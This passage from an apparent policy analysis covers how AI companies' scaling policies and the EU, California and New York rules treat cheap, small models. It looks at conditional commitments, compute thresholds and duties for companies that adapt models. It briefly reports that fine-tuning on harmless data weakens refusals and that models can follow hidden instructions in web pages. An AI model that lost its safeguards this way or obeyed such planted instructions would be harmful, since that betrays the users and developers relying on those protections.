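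Some of Anthropic's promises still depend on what its competitors do. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will match those safeguards. Neither promise applies to a model like Haiku today, but a third could. If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying a release. Because the condition compares Anthropic's cost with the rival's, a thin profit margin on Haiku would not excuse Anthropic from making that effort.

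In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on thezvi, Mowshowitz treated the change as a matter of trust, since Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, was more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises that Anthropic would not keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

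Google DeepMind had made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its framework, where it wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

A rival's low price does not trigger any of these clauses. But some of the companies pushing prices down release free models, which anyone can run without the developer's filters. If one of those models had dangerous biological abilities, OpenAI could invoke its clause for Luna as well as its flagship. A rival's release is less likely to weaken the weapons filters on Haiku, because Anthropic lists them among the measures it will maintain whatever others do.

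The EU Code has no equivalent clause for safety measures, and a company that has signed it may release a model only if it considers the model's own risks acceptable. The Code does exempt a model from its security requirements if a more capable one is free to download. This exemption is mostly sensible, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. As free models improve, more of the cheap commercial models will qualify for it.

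### Gaps where prices are lowest

If companies need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability, increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed computation threshold. Luna could match the benchmark score of a flagship only four months older at a small fraction of the flagship's price. The European Commission can adjust the EU threshold, and it can already classify a model by its abilities. The definitions of a frontier model in California and New York provide no comparable way to cover a small model.

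The rules are also light for companies that adapt someone else's model. Under the EU guidelines, such a company normally takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training computation, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. Far less computation can undo a model's safety training. In experiments by Budathoki and colleagues, fine-tuning on 11,435 harmless instructions was enough to weaken refusals. A small company could fine-tune a free model, sell it cheaply and stay far below the limit.

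The largest gap is in the coverage of ordinary misbehaviour. None of these laws clearly requires a company to publish how often a small model follows hidden instructions in a web page or mishandles a conversation about self-harm. The EU Code mentions public mental health as a risk to consider and the number of users as a possible source of risk, and both are relevant to a free default model. But a company has to consider them only if the model is already in the systemic-risk category.

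The laws require the least of the models on which companies compete hardest on price. The companies' own thresholds have covered some of those models, including Luna and Haiku 5.5, but these thresholds are less stable than laws. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

### The case for lighter duties

Requiring less of clearly weaker models gives evaluators, who are scarce, more time for harder work. Google documented seven Flash and Flash-Lite models between December 2025 and September 2026. If each full evaluation took 20 working days, one team would have needed 28 weeks to evaluate all seven.

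High fixed costs are hardest on small companies, which have fewer sales to spread them over. The Code therefore lets smaller companies give less detail in their reports. Strict rules for every cheap model could also push customers towards free models that nobody monitors.

The Code's version of lighter treatment also rewards companies for assessing their flagship models thoroughly. Unless a model predates the Code, a company can use it as a reference model only after assessing it fully, and that work makes later releases cheaper. A limit based on computation alone doesn't offer this reward, because a small model below the limit is exempt whether or not its maker tested the teacher model.

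These arguments apply to tests of dangerous abilities, not to tests of behaviour. A regulator could let companies rely on a flagship model's weapons tests for their smaller models and still require them to publish each small model's scores on jailbreaks, prompt injection and conversations with vulnerable users.
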